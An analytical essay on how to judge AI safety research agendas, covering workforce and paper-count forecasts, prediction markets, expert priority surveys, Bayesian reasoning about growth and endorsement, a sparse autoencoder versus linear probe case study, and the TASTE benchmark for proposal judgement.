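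Three years later, he checked the curve against a new count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The curve had predicted 484 people for 2025, but he counted 604, so the prediction was about 20% too low.

The accuracy of the 2022 post depends on which prediction for 2025 is derived from it. The fitted curve put the 2022 workforce at about 200 people, well below the 300 McAleese counted. Applying 28% annual growth to his count gives 629 people in 2025, 4% too many. His conclusion that the workforce would grow from 300 to 1,000 by 2030 implies growth of only 16% a year, which gives about 471 people in 2025, 22% too few. He gave no range of uncertainty for 2025, so nobody can say how surprising the outcome should have been.

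The two counts also cover different organisations. McAleese expected the number of organisations to double from about 20 to 40 by the end of the decade, and his 2025 list already has 67 active ones. But 39 of those on the 2025 list date from 2022 or earlier, so by that list's standard the field had nearly reached his target when he set it in 2022.

The same problem affects the staff figures. Growth of 28% a year would have added about 110% in three years, but the like-for-like comparison given earlier put the real increase between 56% and 100%. McAleese therefore seems to have started from too low a number and expected slightly too much growth, and the two errors partly cancelled out. A fair score would need the same list and counting rule at both dates.

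A forecast of a total can be roughly right even when part of the argument for it fails. He expected growth partly because charitable funding would probably keep rising, but FTX, one of the largest new sources, collapsed about six weeks after he posted.

The post could have influenced the field a little. McAleese explained that the count matters because an extra person does more good in a neglected area, which makes a low count an argument for joining. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* also reused his numbers, with minor changes, as one of the three estimates it averaged. But a forum post is unlikely to have created several hundred jobs, so it's reasonable to treat this as a forecast by someone with little influence over the outcome.

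### Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold

Dated public forecasts about a single named agenda are rare, and the best series with known results covers a broader subject. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asked how many preprints on AI safety, interpretability or explainability would appear on arXiv. In *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2021), 39 forecasters gave a median of 583 for the year from January 2021, and the result was 560. Metaculus had earlier asked about a six-month period and later asked about two years.

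| Period | Forecasters | Combined forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 84 | 287 | 260 | 10% too high |
| January 2021 to January 2022 | 39 | 583 | 560 | 4% too high |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 31 | 1,464 | 1,211 | 21% too high |

Paper counts seem to be among the easier things to forecast. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon looked at 16 resolved numerical questions about AI. The forecasters' middle range should have contained the result half the time, but it did so for only two questions, both about how many papers would appear on some topic. Dillon suspected that a forecaster could predict these counts fairly well by extending the existing trend.

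The two-year forecast shows why a trend should also serve as the baseline. Subtracting the one-year figures from the two-year ones gives a rough estimate for the second year alone. Forecasters seem to have expected about 880 papers that year, or 50% growth, but about 650 appeared, or 16% growth. The combined forecast for the two years was off by 21%. Assuming that the pace of the six months to June 2021 would continue unchanged would have given 1,040 papers over two years, which is 14% too low. This comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because forecasting closed in April 2021, before those six months were over.

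These three results are also not fully independent, because the periods overlap. For the two later questions, forecasters could submit estimates until two months into each question's period.

Longer forecasts cannot be scored yet. The Metaculus forecast for the 2021 to 2026 total was 7,121 when forecasting closed in February 2025, and the question is due to resolve on 31 December 2026. By the closing date, forecasters could have looked up four of the six years. Yet the forecast was very uncertain as late as about September 2024, with a middle range of 4,657 to 10,220, perhaps because few people had updated old estimates.

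Metaculus's estimate for the ten years to February 2031 is 14,500 papers. Together, the two estimates imply only about 1,800 papers a year after 2026. The dataset described earlier contains 3,813 safety preprints from 2025 alone, though its search terms differ and nearly half of those papers concern RLHF. If Metaculus's own search shows a similar rise, the ten-year estimate will be far too low, even though forecasters overestimated growth over two years.

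Metaculus also has forecasts for papers on reinforcement learning and on few-shot learning, which is learning a task from a handful of examples. Safety funders have not promoted either subject the way they have promoted interpretability. If forecasters underestimated all three by similar amounts, the likely cause is growth in machine learning generally. If they underestimated safety papers by more than the other two, something else would have to explain the difference, and announcements could be one such cause.

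A market on Manifold, where people trade on outcomes with play money, comes closer to forecasting a single agenda. *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) covered a list of research questions that Neel Nanda had published in December 2022. Despite its title, the market counted problems with any existing work listed in a public table, solved or not. The count was 12 (6%) in July 2023, and the market settled at 14%, or about 28 problems. Eight people traded on it. The result depends on how diligently somebody updated the table, and Nanda's list was itself an invitation to do the work that the market counted.

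Another market, Manifold's *In 2025, will I believe that aligning automated AI research AI should...*, depended on whether its creator would come to think that the largest share of the field should work on aligning AI systems that do AI research. It resolved no, although its price was 59% at one point. One trader commented that they had bought shares because OpenAI's Superalignment announcement suggested that OpenAI considered the problem a priority. The announcement therefore influenced at least one forecast of what the field ought to do, but the market's outcome measured neither papers nor staff.

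Some forecasting questions are broader still. Metaculus launched a series on the future of AI using some of the questions that Arb Research had identified, on subjects such as labs' safety teams. Knowing whether a lab has a safety team is little help in predicting which agendas that team will pursue.

### An expert survey that advises funders

A survey measures what experts think when they answer it, but publishing the results can also change what funders do. The main survey of AI safety research priorities was meant to influence funders in this way.

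*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 515 researchers to rate the parts of a list of 105 research sub-areas that they knew well, and 53 did so. They rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the sub-area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked the sub-areas by multiplying their average scores for importance and tractability.

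| Sub-area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
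| Tests of cyberattack ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

A single rating could change the order. If one of the three people who rated the importance of the top sub-area had given it 4 instead of 5, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. Another 29 sub-areas had too few ratings to rank. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

Many of the respondents probably rated their own specialities. The organisers recruited largely by inviting researchers whose papers exemplified each sub-area, and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. This produced informed answers, but it also meant asking people whether their own subject deserves $10 million. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can correct for this. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one direction both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal for funders, but it is unsurprising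 given who was answering.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders pay for independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight and places to test groups of interacting AI systems. They also suggest that governments list research gaps as official priorities, "thereby signaling their interest and spurring investment", so the announcement itself is meant to attract funding. They worry that without such guidance, money will go to the most visible labs and the prevailing approaches.

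Of the two ratings, only tractability comes close to a forecast. It specifies a sum ($10 million), a period (two years) and a result ("significant, measurable progress"), and the two years are nearly over for answers given in early 2025. But it is conditional on somebody spending the money, so a sub-area that received nothing can't count against the experts. The result also needs a definition. The survey asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress, and an analyst could use their answers rather than choose a standard after seeing the results. A rating of 4 isn't a probability, so an analyst could at most test whether higher-rated sub-areas made more progress for similar amounts of money.

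Whether the survey itself caused growth is a separate question, which its small samples make easier to test. O'Brien and colleagues published a list of the 15 most promising sub-areas. Control of untrusted models ranked last, with four ratings for each statement. With samples this small, luck probably decided which sub-areas near the cut-off made the list. Growth in those just inside could be compared with growth in those just outside, as in the Dutch comparison of narrow winners and losers, although here the winners gained only a place on the list. The cut-off isn't clean, since two of the 15 fall short of the stated minimum for tractability, and with so few sub-areas the comparison could detect only a large effect.

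Anyone who tried this would also have to account for Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals, which was open while experts were still answering the survey. The survey cites the call and matches two of its topics to a sub-area on hidden capabilities. If that sub-area has grown since, the money is a more likely cause than the ranking.

### The Singapore Consensus of 2025

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of the 2026 list of priorities from Singapore, set out to record points of broad agreement among researchers. A committee wrote a draft, more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025, and the final version appeared on 8 May. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff of several governments' AI safety institutes, and someone from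 the funder Schmidt Sciences.

It measures what these people could agree on rather than what they considered most important. The draft also drew on priorities that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British institute had already published, so a topic that appears in all five documents has not been independently judged important five times.

The document is also a signal, since it calls for faster investment in safety research. But it can't be scored as a forecast, because it has no ranking and predicts no growth by any date. It also can't be graded on whether commitments were met, because the contributors took part as individuals and their employers made no promises.

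An analyst could now check whether the listed topics have grown since May 2025, but it would be hard to find topics to compare them with, because the list covers most of technical AI safety. The best candidates would be topics added or removed between the consultation draft and the final version, if there were any and the organisers kept the drafts. The analyst would also have to check how the Consensus uses each term. It uses "control" to mean monitoring any AI system after it has been built and intervening where necessary, and its section on control also covers society's resilience. Growth across that whole area would be weak evidence of growth in the much narrower agenda known as AI control.

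### Forecasts and statements of intent

"We will spend $40 million on these topics" is a statement of intent. One can score it on whether the funder spends the money, but spending it doesn't show that the funder can predict what other people will do.

A statement is an intention if the speaker could make it false just by changing their mind. If it also depends on people the speaker doesn't control, at least part of it is a forecast. Many announcements combine the two. For example, a foundation might say that it will fund 30 control projects and that control papers will double by 2028. The first claim is an intention and can be scored as a promise kept or broken. The second is a forecast, though the foundation is funding work that would help make it true.

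GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, publishes forecasts that fall in between. It predicts both the results of programmes it supports and its own decisions, such as whether it will fund more hospital programmes of a certain kind by 2027. GiveWell will make that decision itself, but presumably based on evidence it doesn't have yet. It has also put some of its questions on Metaculus, where outsiders can answer them. Outsiders don't make a funder's decisions, so they have to predict them.

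An AI safety funder could do the same with next year's priorities. If outsiders predicted them easily, researchers could have predicted them too, and some may have changed topic before the announcement. That would make the announcement's measured effect too small.

It is hard to score even whether a pledge was kept when its terms are as vague as those of OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team. It is easier to check whether OpenAI replaced the team after disbanding it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists OpenAI's safety teams and finds no named successor.

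### What each indicator needs

The more a speaker can affect an agenda's growth, the less an accurate forecast reveals about their foresight.

| Indicator | Speaker's influence on growth | What one can score | What the score needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecast | None through readers | Accuracy, and foresight if the forecaster stays out of the agenda | A register of every forecast sealed |
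| Public forecast by someone with few readers | Slight | Accuracy and foresight | A simple trend to beat |
| Public forecast by someone influential | Large | Accuracy | Matched agendas, or outsiders' forecasts from just before |
| Expert survey | Indirect, through funders | Ratings tied to a checkable event | A record of which sub-areas got the money; near misses for comparison |
| Funder's commitment | Large | Delivery | An amount, a topic and a deadline; rejected applicants and non-applicants to estimate the effect |
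| Lab's announcement | Large inside the lab | Delivery | Staff and computing power before and after, including moves between teams |
| Past counts | Usually slight | Nothing until someone states a rule for extending them | Search terms and lists that stay the same |

A forecaster can seal a forecast by writing it down and hiding it until the outcome is known. They can give it to a third party or publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. Nobody can practically work out an unpredictable text from its hash, but once the forecaster reveals the text, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. The text should include some random characters, because otherwise a reader could calculate the hash of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

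Researchers can't react to a sealed forecast, so ordinary scoring rules reward honesty again. But the forecaster has to register every sealed forecast and later open them all, because someone who sealed ten different predictions for the same agenda and opened only the best would seem more accurate than they are. Sealing also doesn't stop a forecast from influencing the forecaster's own behaviour. If a funder privately expects AI control research to double and backs it for that reason, the forecast has affected the outcome even though no outsider saw it.

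Open Philanthropy's internal forecasts come fairly close to this arrangement. Prieto (2022) explains in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* that staff investigating a grant often predict its results, such as a 70% chance that the recipient will reach a certain milestone within a year. These forecasts are conditional on Open Philanthropy making the grant, which is the form that theory favours. However, staff also write an internal case for each grant they recommend. If the person who approves the grant sees the forecasts, they can affect who gets the money, and an investigator who wants the grant approved has a reason to sound confident.

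The scoring also has weaknesses. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* warns that the person who made a prediction usually scores it too, and that the scored predictions may not be representative of the rest. A grant's milestones also don't measure the growth of an agenda. A funder that wanted to test how well it forecasts agenda growth could ask staff with no say over grants to make sealed forecasts for every agenda, then have someone else score them.

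Outsiders can supply the missing baseline for an influential person's public forecast. Suppose traders in a prediction market expect 80 control papers next year, a large funder predicts 100, and the traders raise their estimate to 95. The increase of 15 is their estimate of what the funder's statement changed or revealed. They may think the statement will attract researchers, or that the funder knows about unpublished results. Either belief would raise their estimate, so the increase is an upper limit on what they attribute to influence, provided no other news arrived at the same time.

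Every other score depends on past counts, but these become a forecast only when somebody states a rule, such as "the last two years' growth will continue". Forecasters should write down the rule and the search terms before the new figures arrive because, as McAleese's list of organisations shows, a longer list can easily be mistaken for growth.

### A correct forecast and its baseline

Suppose a funder announces an agenda that produces 50 papers a year and says there is a 90% chance that its output will double within two years. Output reaches 100 papers a year in that time, so the forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.01.

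Suppose that several matched agendas, which had also been producing 50 papers a year and growing at the same rate, reached an average of 80 without any announcement. The announced agenda would probably have gained about 30 of its 50 extra papers anyway. The announcement may have caused the other 20.

| | Before | Two years later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced agenda | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Matched agendas, on average | 50 | 80 | 30 |
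| Difference | 0 | 20 | 20 |

On these figures, the agenda would not have doubled if the funder had said nothing, so the forecast "It will double" may have come true because the funder made it. A funder with foresight could have forecast about 80 papers without the announcement and about 100 with it. Only the second number can be checked directly, and the first has to be estimated from the matched agendas.

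We can say only that the announcement may have caused the 20-paper gap, because an average hides how much the matched agendas differ. If five of them finished at 62, 70, 78, 88 and 102 papers, their average would be 80, but one would have beaten the announced agenda without an announcement. A gap of 20 would then be well within ordinary variation. If they all finished between 77 and 83, the announcement, or something else peculiar to that agenda, would be a much more convincing explanation.

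Relabelling could shrink the effect further. If it accounts for eight of the 20 papers, the announcement produced at most 12 papers of new work. The forecast would still have been accurate, since it was about papers with that label.

### When accuracy is enough

Someone who uses forecasts for planning could object that the cause of the growth doesn't matter for their purposes. A conference organiser who expects 100 interpretability papers needs reviewers for all 100, even if a funder's announcement led to 20 of them. A forecast that excluded the announcement's effect would give 80, and the organiser would recruit too few reviewers.

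The objection is right for this kind of user, as it is for anyone whose decision depends only on the total and who can't noticeably change that total. A university deciding how many places to offer on a course is mostly in this position, and so is a company that rents computing power to researchers. They should choose whichever forecaster has been most accurate, even if that accuracy comes from the forecaster's influence.

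People who rely on a funder's forecasts need its influence to last. The funder's record of correct forecasts may depend on its budget, and if the budget shrinks, the next forecast can fail even if the funder's judgement is as good as ever. This matters more to a student who expects to be looking for a job in five years than to an organiser planning next summer's conference.

The objection fails for anyone deciding whether to intervene. If a funder's first announcement added perhaps 20 papers but the funder believes it added 50, it will expect too much from a second. A government that copies the funder could make the same mistake with more money. The objection also fails for anyone choosing whose judgement to trust. A foundation that correctly predicted the growth of ten agendas it funded has given no evidence that it can identify an eleventh that will grow with someone else's funding.

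## What growth and endorsement show about whether an agenda is promising

A funder who correctly predicts an agenda's growth may still have backed a poor agenda. Growth is evidence of promise only to the extent that promising agendas grow more often than unpromising ones given the same publicity. If a prominent announcement makes almost any agenda grow, growth after the announcement is very weak evidence that the agenda is good.

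### How publicity weakens the evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to calculate how much an agenda's growth should change the probability that it is promising. As an illustrative example, suppose every agenda is either promising or unpromising, and 30 out of 100 are promising, so the prior probability that any one of them is promising is 0.3. Without an announcement, a promising agenda has a 0.5 chance of growing and an unpromising one has a 0.1 chance. On average, 15 of the 30 promising agendas and 7 of the 70 unpromising ones grow. Since 15 of the 22 growing agendas are promising, an agenda's growth raises the probability that it is promising from 0.3 to about 0.68.

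Now suppose each agenda gets a strong announcement, which raises the chance of growth to 0.9 for promising agendas and 0.8 for unpromising ones. Then 27 promising agendas and 56 unpromising ones grow. Only 27 of the 83 are promising, so learning that an agenda grew raises the probability that it is promising from 0.3 to about 0.33.

If promising agendas grow with probability g and unpromising ones with probability u, the probability that an agenda that grew is promising is 0.3g / (0.3g + 0.7u). This depends only on the ratio of g to u, which is 5 without the announcement and 1.125 with it.

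| | Growth if promising | Growth if unpromising | Probability of promise after growth | Probability of promise after no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Strong announcement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The last column is less obvious. Agendas rarely fail to grow after a strong announcement, and on these numbers such a failure lowers the probability of promise to 0.18. Growth is therefore almost no evidence that a heavily promoted agenda is promising, but failure to grow is still some evidence that it isn't.

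Listeners in the Music Lab eventually recognized the best songs, but similar recognition of merit is less likely in AI safety because feedback is slower.

### When an endorsement is evidence in its own right

The calculation assumed that the announcement carried no information, as if the funder had chosen the agenda at random. But funders and labs often know things that outsiders don't. Funders read unpublished proposals, and labs can test methods on models that outsiders can't study. Their endorsement can therefore be evidence that an agenda is promising, even if its later growth isn't.

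An endorsement adds evidence that an agenda is promising only if the endorser favours promising agendas more often than unpromising ones, and for reasons that readers couldn't already see. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of topics is a doubtful case, because the funder said it favoured areas its evaluators already knew. A lab probably provides stronger evidence when it moves its own researchers onto an agenda than when it only praises it, since it gives up the other work they would have done, though it may still care more about improving its product than about making it safer.

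Suppose 30 of 100 agendas are promising, and a funder endorses 60% of the promising ones and 20% of the others. It will endorse 18 promising agendas and 14 others, so an endorsement raises the probability that an agenda is promising from 0.3 to about 0.56. If endorsed agendas then grow with probability 0.9 when they are promising and 0.8 when they are not, seeing growth as well raises that probability only to about 0.59.

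An observer who forgets that the endorsement caused most of the growth might apply the original chances of 0.5 and 0.1 and arrive at 0.87. This counts the funder's opinion twice, once as an endorsement and once as the growth it produced. The mistake is easy to make because the growth involves hundreds of people who each seem to have judged the agenda independently. It gets worse if a second funder joins because the agenda is growing, and the observer counts that as a third piece of evidence.

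### What money and numbers can add

Supporters of a large agenda can also reply that money and people make it productive as well as large. Although funding can't make an agenda promising, it can help a promising one produce results, but only if newcomers do new work instead of renaming old work and more labour can help to solve the problem. Where both conditions hold, the results are better evidence of promise than the headcount.

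Announcing a priority can also be valuable when the choice of agenda is arbitrary, because it concentrates researchers. Suppose control and scalable oversight would each produce a useful tool with 40 researchers and nothing with 20. If there are only 40 researchers, splitting them evenly produces nothing, but a funder could pick one agenda by coin toss, announce it, and get a tool if everyone joins. The agenda's growth would then show that researchers coordinated, but not that they chose the better agenda.

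This argument holds only if the benefits of working together are still rising at the agenda's actual size and the chosen agenda is nearly as good as the alternatives. The first condition is plausible for an agenda growing from five people to 40, but less plausible for one growing from 400 to 800, where growth may mainly take people away from other work.

### Evidence that publicity can't easily produce

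An announcement can bring in people and papers within a year or two, but it can't directly make a method work. A better sign of promise is a result that beats a baseline, the simplest reasonable way of doing the same job. Replication by an independent group helps because that group has less reason to want the result. Use by people with no stake in the agenda is also informative, since an engineer who needs to catch harmful requests will usually drop a tool that doesn't help.

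An agenda's survival after its targeted funding ends is the slowest sign of promise to appear. The effects of targeted grants in biomedicine faded after four to five years, so researchers who stay on a topic for longer than that without such funding probably think it is promising, though they may just have skills that are hard to use elsewhere.

As with growth, the strength of each sign as evidence depends on how much more often it appears for promising agendas than for unpromising ones. Publicity affects all of these signs somewhat. For example, it can attract more researchers, who make more attempts and so have more successes, including lucky ones.

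### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognise, so that they could tell what the model was representing by looking at which features were active.

Interpretability researchers put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SAEs as an effective way to discover interpretable features and proposed a better version in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. DeepMind's interpretability team had said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

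The features were hard to evaluate because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare them with. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, reported a more practical test. If SAEs were as useful as people hoped, they should help with some task that outsiders cared about. The team chose detecting harmful requests, including those with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals.

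The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight a model's internal activity. The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. It expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and a detector restricted to a few SAE features to avoid those patterns and perform better on new prompts.

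The opposite happened. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that used a single SAE feature did worse. Those that used five or more scored almost as well as the probe, but still did worse on new prompts than on familiar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat data helped, but not enough to match the probe.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the comparison. That cleanup also helped the linear probe, so the test slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

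Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, speculated that the community had somewhat over-invested in them, and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They still thought SAEs useful for exploring mysterious behaviour and didn't recommend abandoning them. Several of them had helped to develop SAEs and had reason to hope for a better result, so their conclusion is more credible than the same one from a rival group.

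Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the test had measured. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce detectors that work better on new prompts, because that depends on whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. He also thought some failures should count against interpretability more broadly, because if a simple method that doesn't involve understanding the model does a job well, the job needs less interpretability than people had assumed.

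Comparing a method with a baseline can change what its success shows, as in one of Marks's own examples. He and his colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without data that labelled gender separately. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. The SAE result was still correct, but the task was easier than it had looked, and Marks became less confident that the method would work on harder tasks.

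The DeepMind team said its own test would not have been enough to change its direction. It also relied on parallel projects, which found negative results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE detectors with simple alternatives across many datasets and found little advantage for SAEs. That study was only partly independent of DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Apollo Research, a separate group, tested the detection of deceptive behaviour and also found that linear probes beat SAEs. Another study found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology.

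Researchers have no list of the true concepts in a real model to check SAEs against, so a later paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), tested them on artificial data whose features were all known. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activity in ways that matter, but 9% is far from a complete account of what a model represents.

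In October 2026, Nick Cammarata found that most neuron signals in one language model had a single main function. Researchers built SAEs partly to separate concepts that they thought were mixed together in individual neurons. If the finding holds for other models, there will be less to separate, which could further weaken the case for SAEs. At the end of 2026, the evidence supports using SAEs to explore data and generate hypotheses, but offers little support for the original hope of a complete and accurate dictionary.

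The growth figures didn't show that SAEs, one of interpretability's central methods, were losing support. Interpretability preprints more than doubled in 2025, the year of the main negative results on SAEs. Some of those preprints reported that SAEs didn't work, but they raised the count as much as successes would have. Others may have reflected the turn to "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses linear probes, the baseline that had beaten SAEs.

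### When the signs become targets

If funders start rewarding victories over baselines, even honest researchers will look for baselines they can beat. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the researchers who ran the many-dataset comparison were repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to win, and a team with the same hope but less time might have published the promising result.

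Researchers can also choose the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that several earlier studies that reported success each examined one example in detail, with baselines of varying rigour, and that surprisingly few people had published failures.

As a rough calculation, suppose a promising method beats the baseline on half of all tasks and an unpromising one does so on a tenth. One win on a task chosen in advance raises the probability that the method is promising from 0.3 to 0.68, the same increase as from unprompted growth. But a team that tries ten unrelated tasks and publishes only its best result will get at least one win 65% of the time if the method is unpromising, and almost always if it is promising. The published win then raises the probability only to about 0.40. If someone outside the team chose the task and the baseline beforehand, that would restore most of the lost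 information.

Replication becomes less useful if a funder pays its own grantees to do it, or if groups confirm the easy results and leave the important ones untested. Teams that look separate can also overlap a lot, as in the SAE studies, so a reader should check who wrote each paper before treating two studies as independent.

Use by outsiders can also be a misleading sign that an agenda is promising. The wide adoption of RLHF, for instance, is mainly evidence that it makes better products, and a company might adopt a safety tool because regulators or customers expect one. Better signs would be that the tool has changed a decision, such as by delaying a model's release, and that the company keeps using it when a cheaper one is available.

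Survival after funding ends is probably the hardest sign of promise to fake, but researchers can still apply an agenda's name to whatever they do next, or continue the same work under a label that another funder prefers. Scalable oversight outlived OpenAI's Superalignment team, but Anthropic and the British government supported it, so it never really lost funding. Survival is also an unfair test for agendas that need a lot of computing power, because a promising one could disappear within months of losing its funding if nobody can afford the experiments.

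### Judging promise directly

Instead of inferring promise from growth or endorsement, a funder could ask experienced researchers to read the proposals. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton present a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, in which the task is to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. They estimate that other researchers pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

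Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Two researchers scoring alone agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time.

Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. The 77% figure further restricts these to pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. A stricter measure of agreement gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% and 83% figures therefore describe cases in which somebody confidently saw a large difference. For a funder choosing between two proposals that both look decent, the 53% figure is a closer match.

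Researchers with some skill could still agree only 53% of the time. Two judges who are each right 62% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree about that often. Some of the mistakes were also avoidable. Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading the proposal. They attributed another 23% to different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% to giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the judges had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

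High agreement wouldn't prove that the judges were accurate. TASTE measures whether judges agree with other researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones work. The ten judges came from two organisations, the mentoring programme MATS and the research centre Constellation, where people presumably hear about the same announcements. If an announcement had convinced all ten that control was promising, they would agree more often about control proposals without being more accurate. Expert judgement is still useful, but publicity can influence it before anyone reads a proposal.

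The AI model Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. Models also tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to.

AI models that do well on other tasks don't necessarily judge proposals well. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance on TASTE. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) reports a rerun in which two newer models also scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But there is no sign yet that a funder could rely on an AI system to judge proposals.

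Other benchmarks compare judgements with what happened later, but this has the same problem as using growth to judge an agenda. *TastyBench* asks models to rank 38 papers on reinforcement learning and treats the ranking by citations per month in each paper's first 15 months as correct. A famous lab's announcement can change how often a paper is cited. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores a model by how closely its proposals, written from papers available in 2025, match what researchers published in 2026. A model that had learned to favour fashionable research would do well on either test. If funders then used that model to choose agendas, their funding would help make its forecasts come true.

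### Agendas that nobody has endorsed

In the first calculation, failure to grow lowered the probability that an unannounced agenda was promising from 0.3 to 0.19. That result assumed that promising agendas have an even chance of growing without an endorsement. In a field with few large funders, such growth may be much rarer. If the chances were 0.1 for a promising agenda and 0.02 for an unpromising one, growth would be as strong a sign as before, because the ratio is still 5. But failure to grow would lower the probability only from 0.3 to 0.28, so it would show little except that nobody had endorsed the agenda.

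The records of the field have the same weakness. *Methodology*, which explains how Arb Research compiled its 2025 survey, says that the survey mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about, and that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance. The survey had about 800 links, up from 300 the year before, partly because the field had grown and partly because the compilers "looked harder". Similarly, some sub-areas in the 2025 expert survey of research priorities received too few ratings to rank. A funder who relied on either survey could easily mistake an obscure agenda for a poor one.

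Obscurity is not a reason to favor an agenda, though. The agenda in the example still has only a 0.28 chance of being promising, and researchers may have looked at it privately and given up. Some evidence suggests that ideas nobody else pursues tend to be worse. When experts reviewed proposals for *IdeaTaste* without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, the AI proposals that fared worst were those whose ideas no human paper shared. This is weak evidence about neglected agendas in AI safety, because the reviewers may have shared the field's preferences and an AI system's unusual ideas may be worse than a person's.

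The cheapest way to learn more about whether an agenda is promising is usually to fund a test it could fail. The comparison of SAEs with linear probes needed a few thousand prompts and an existing model, far less than the years of earlier research required. A small grant could pay for a similar comparison in an agenda with five researchers, provided it already has a method to test. An agenda that is still mostly theory may have no baseline to beat yet, and a funder can judge it by little except the arguments and its opinion of the people making them.
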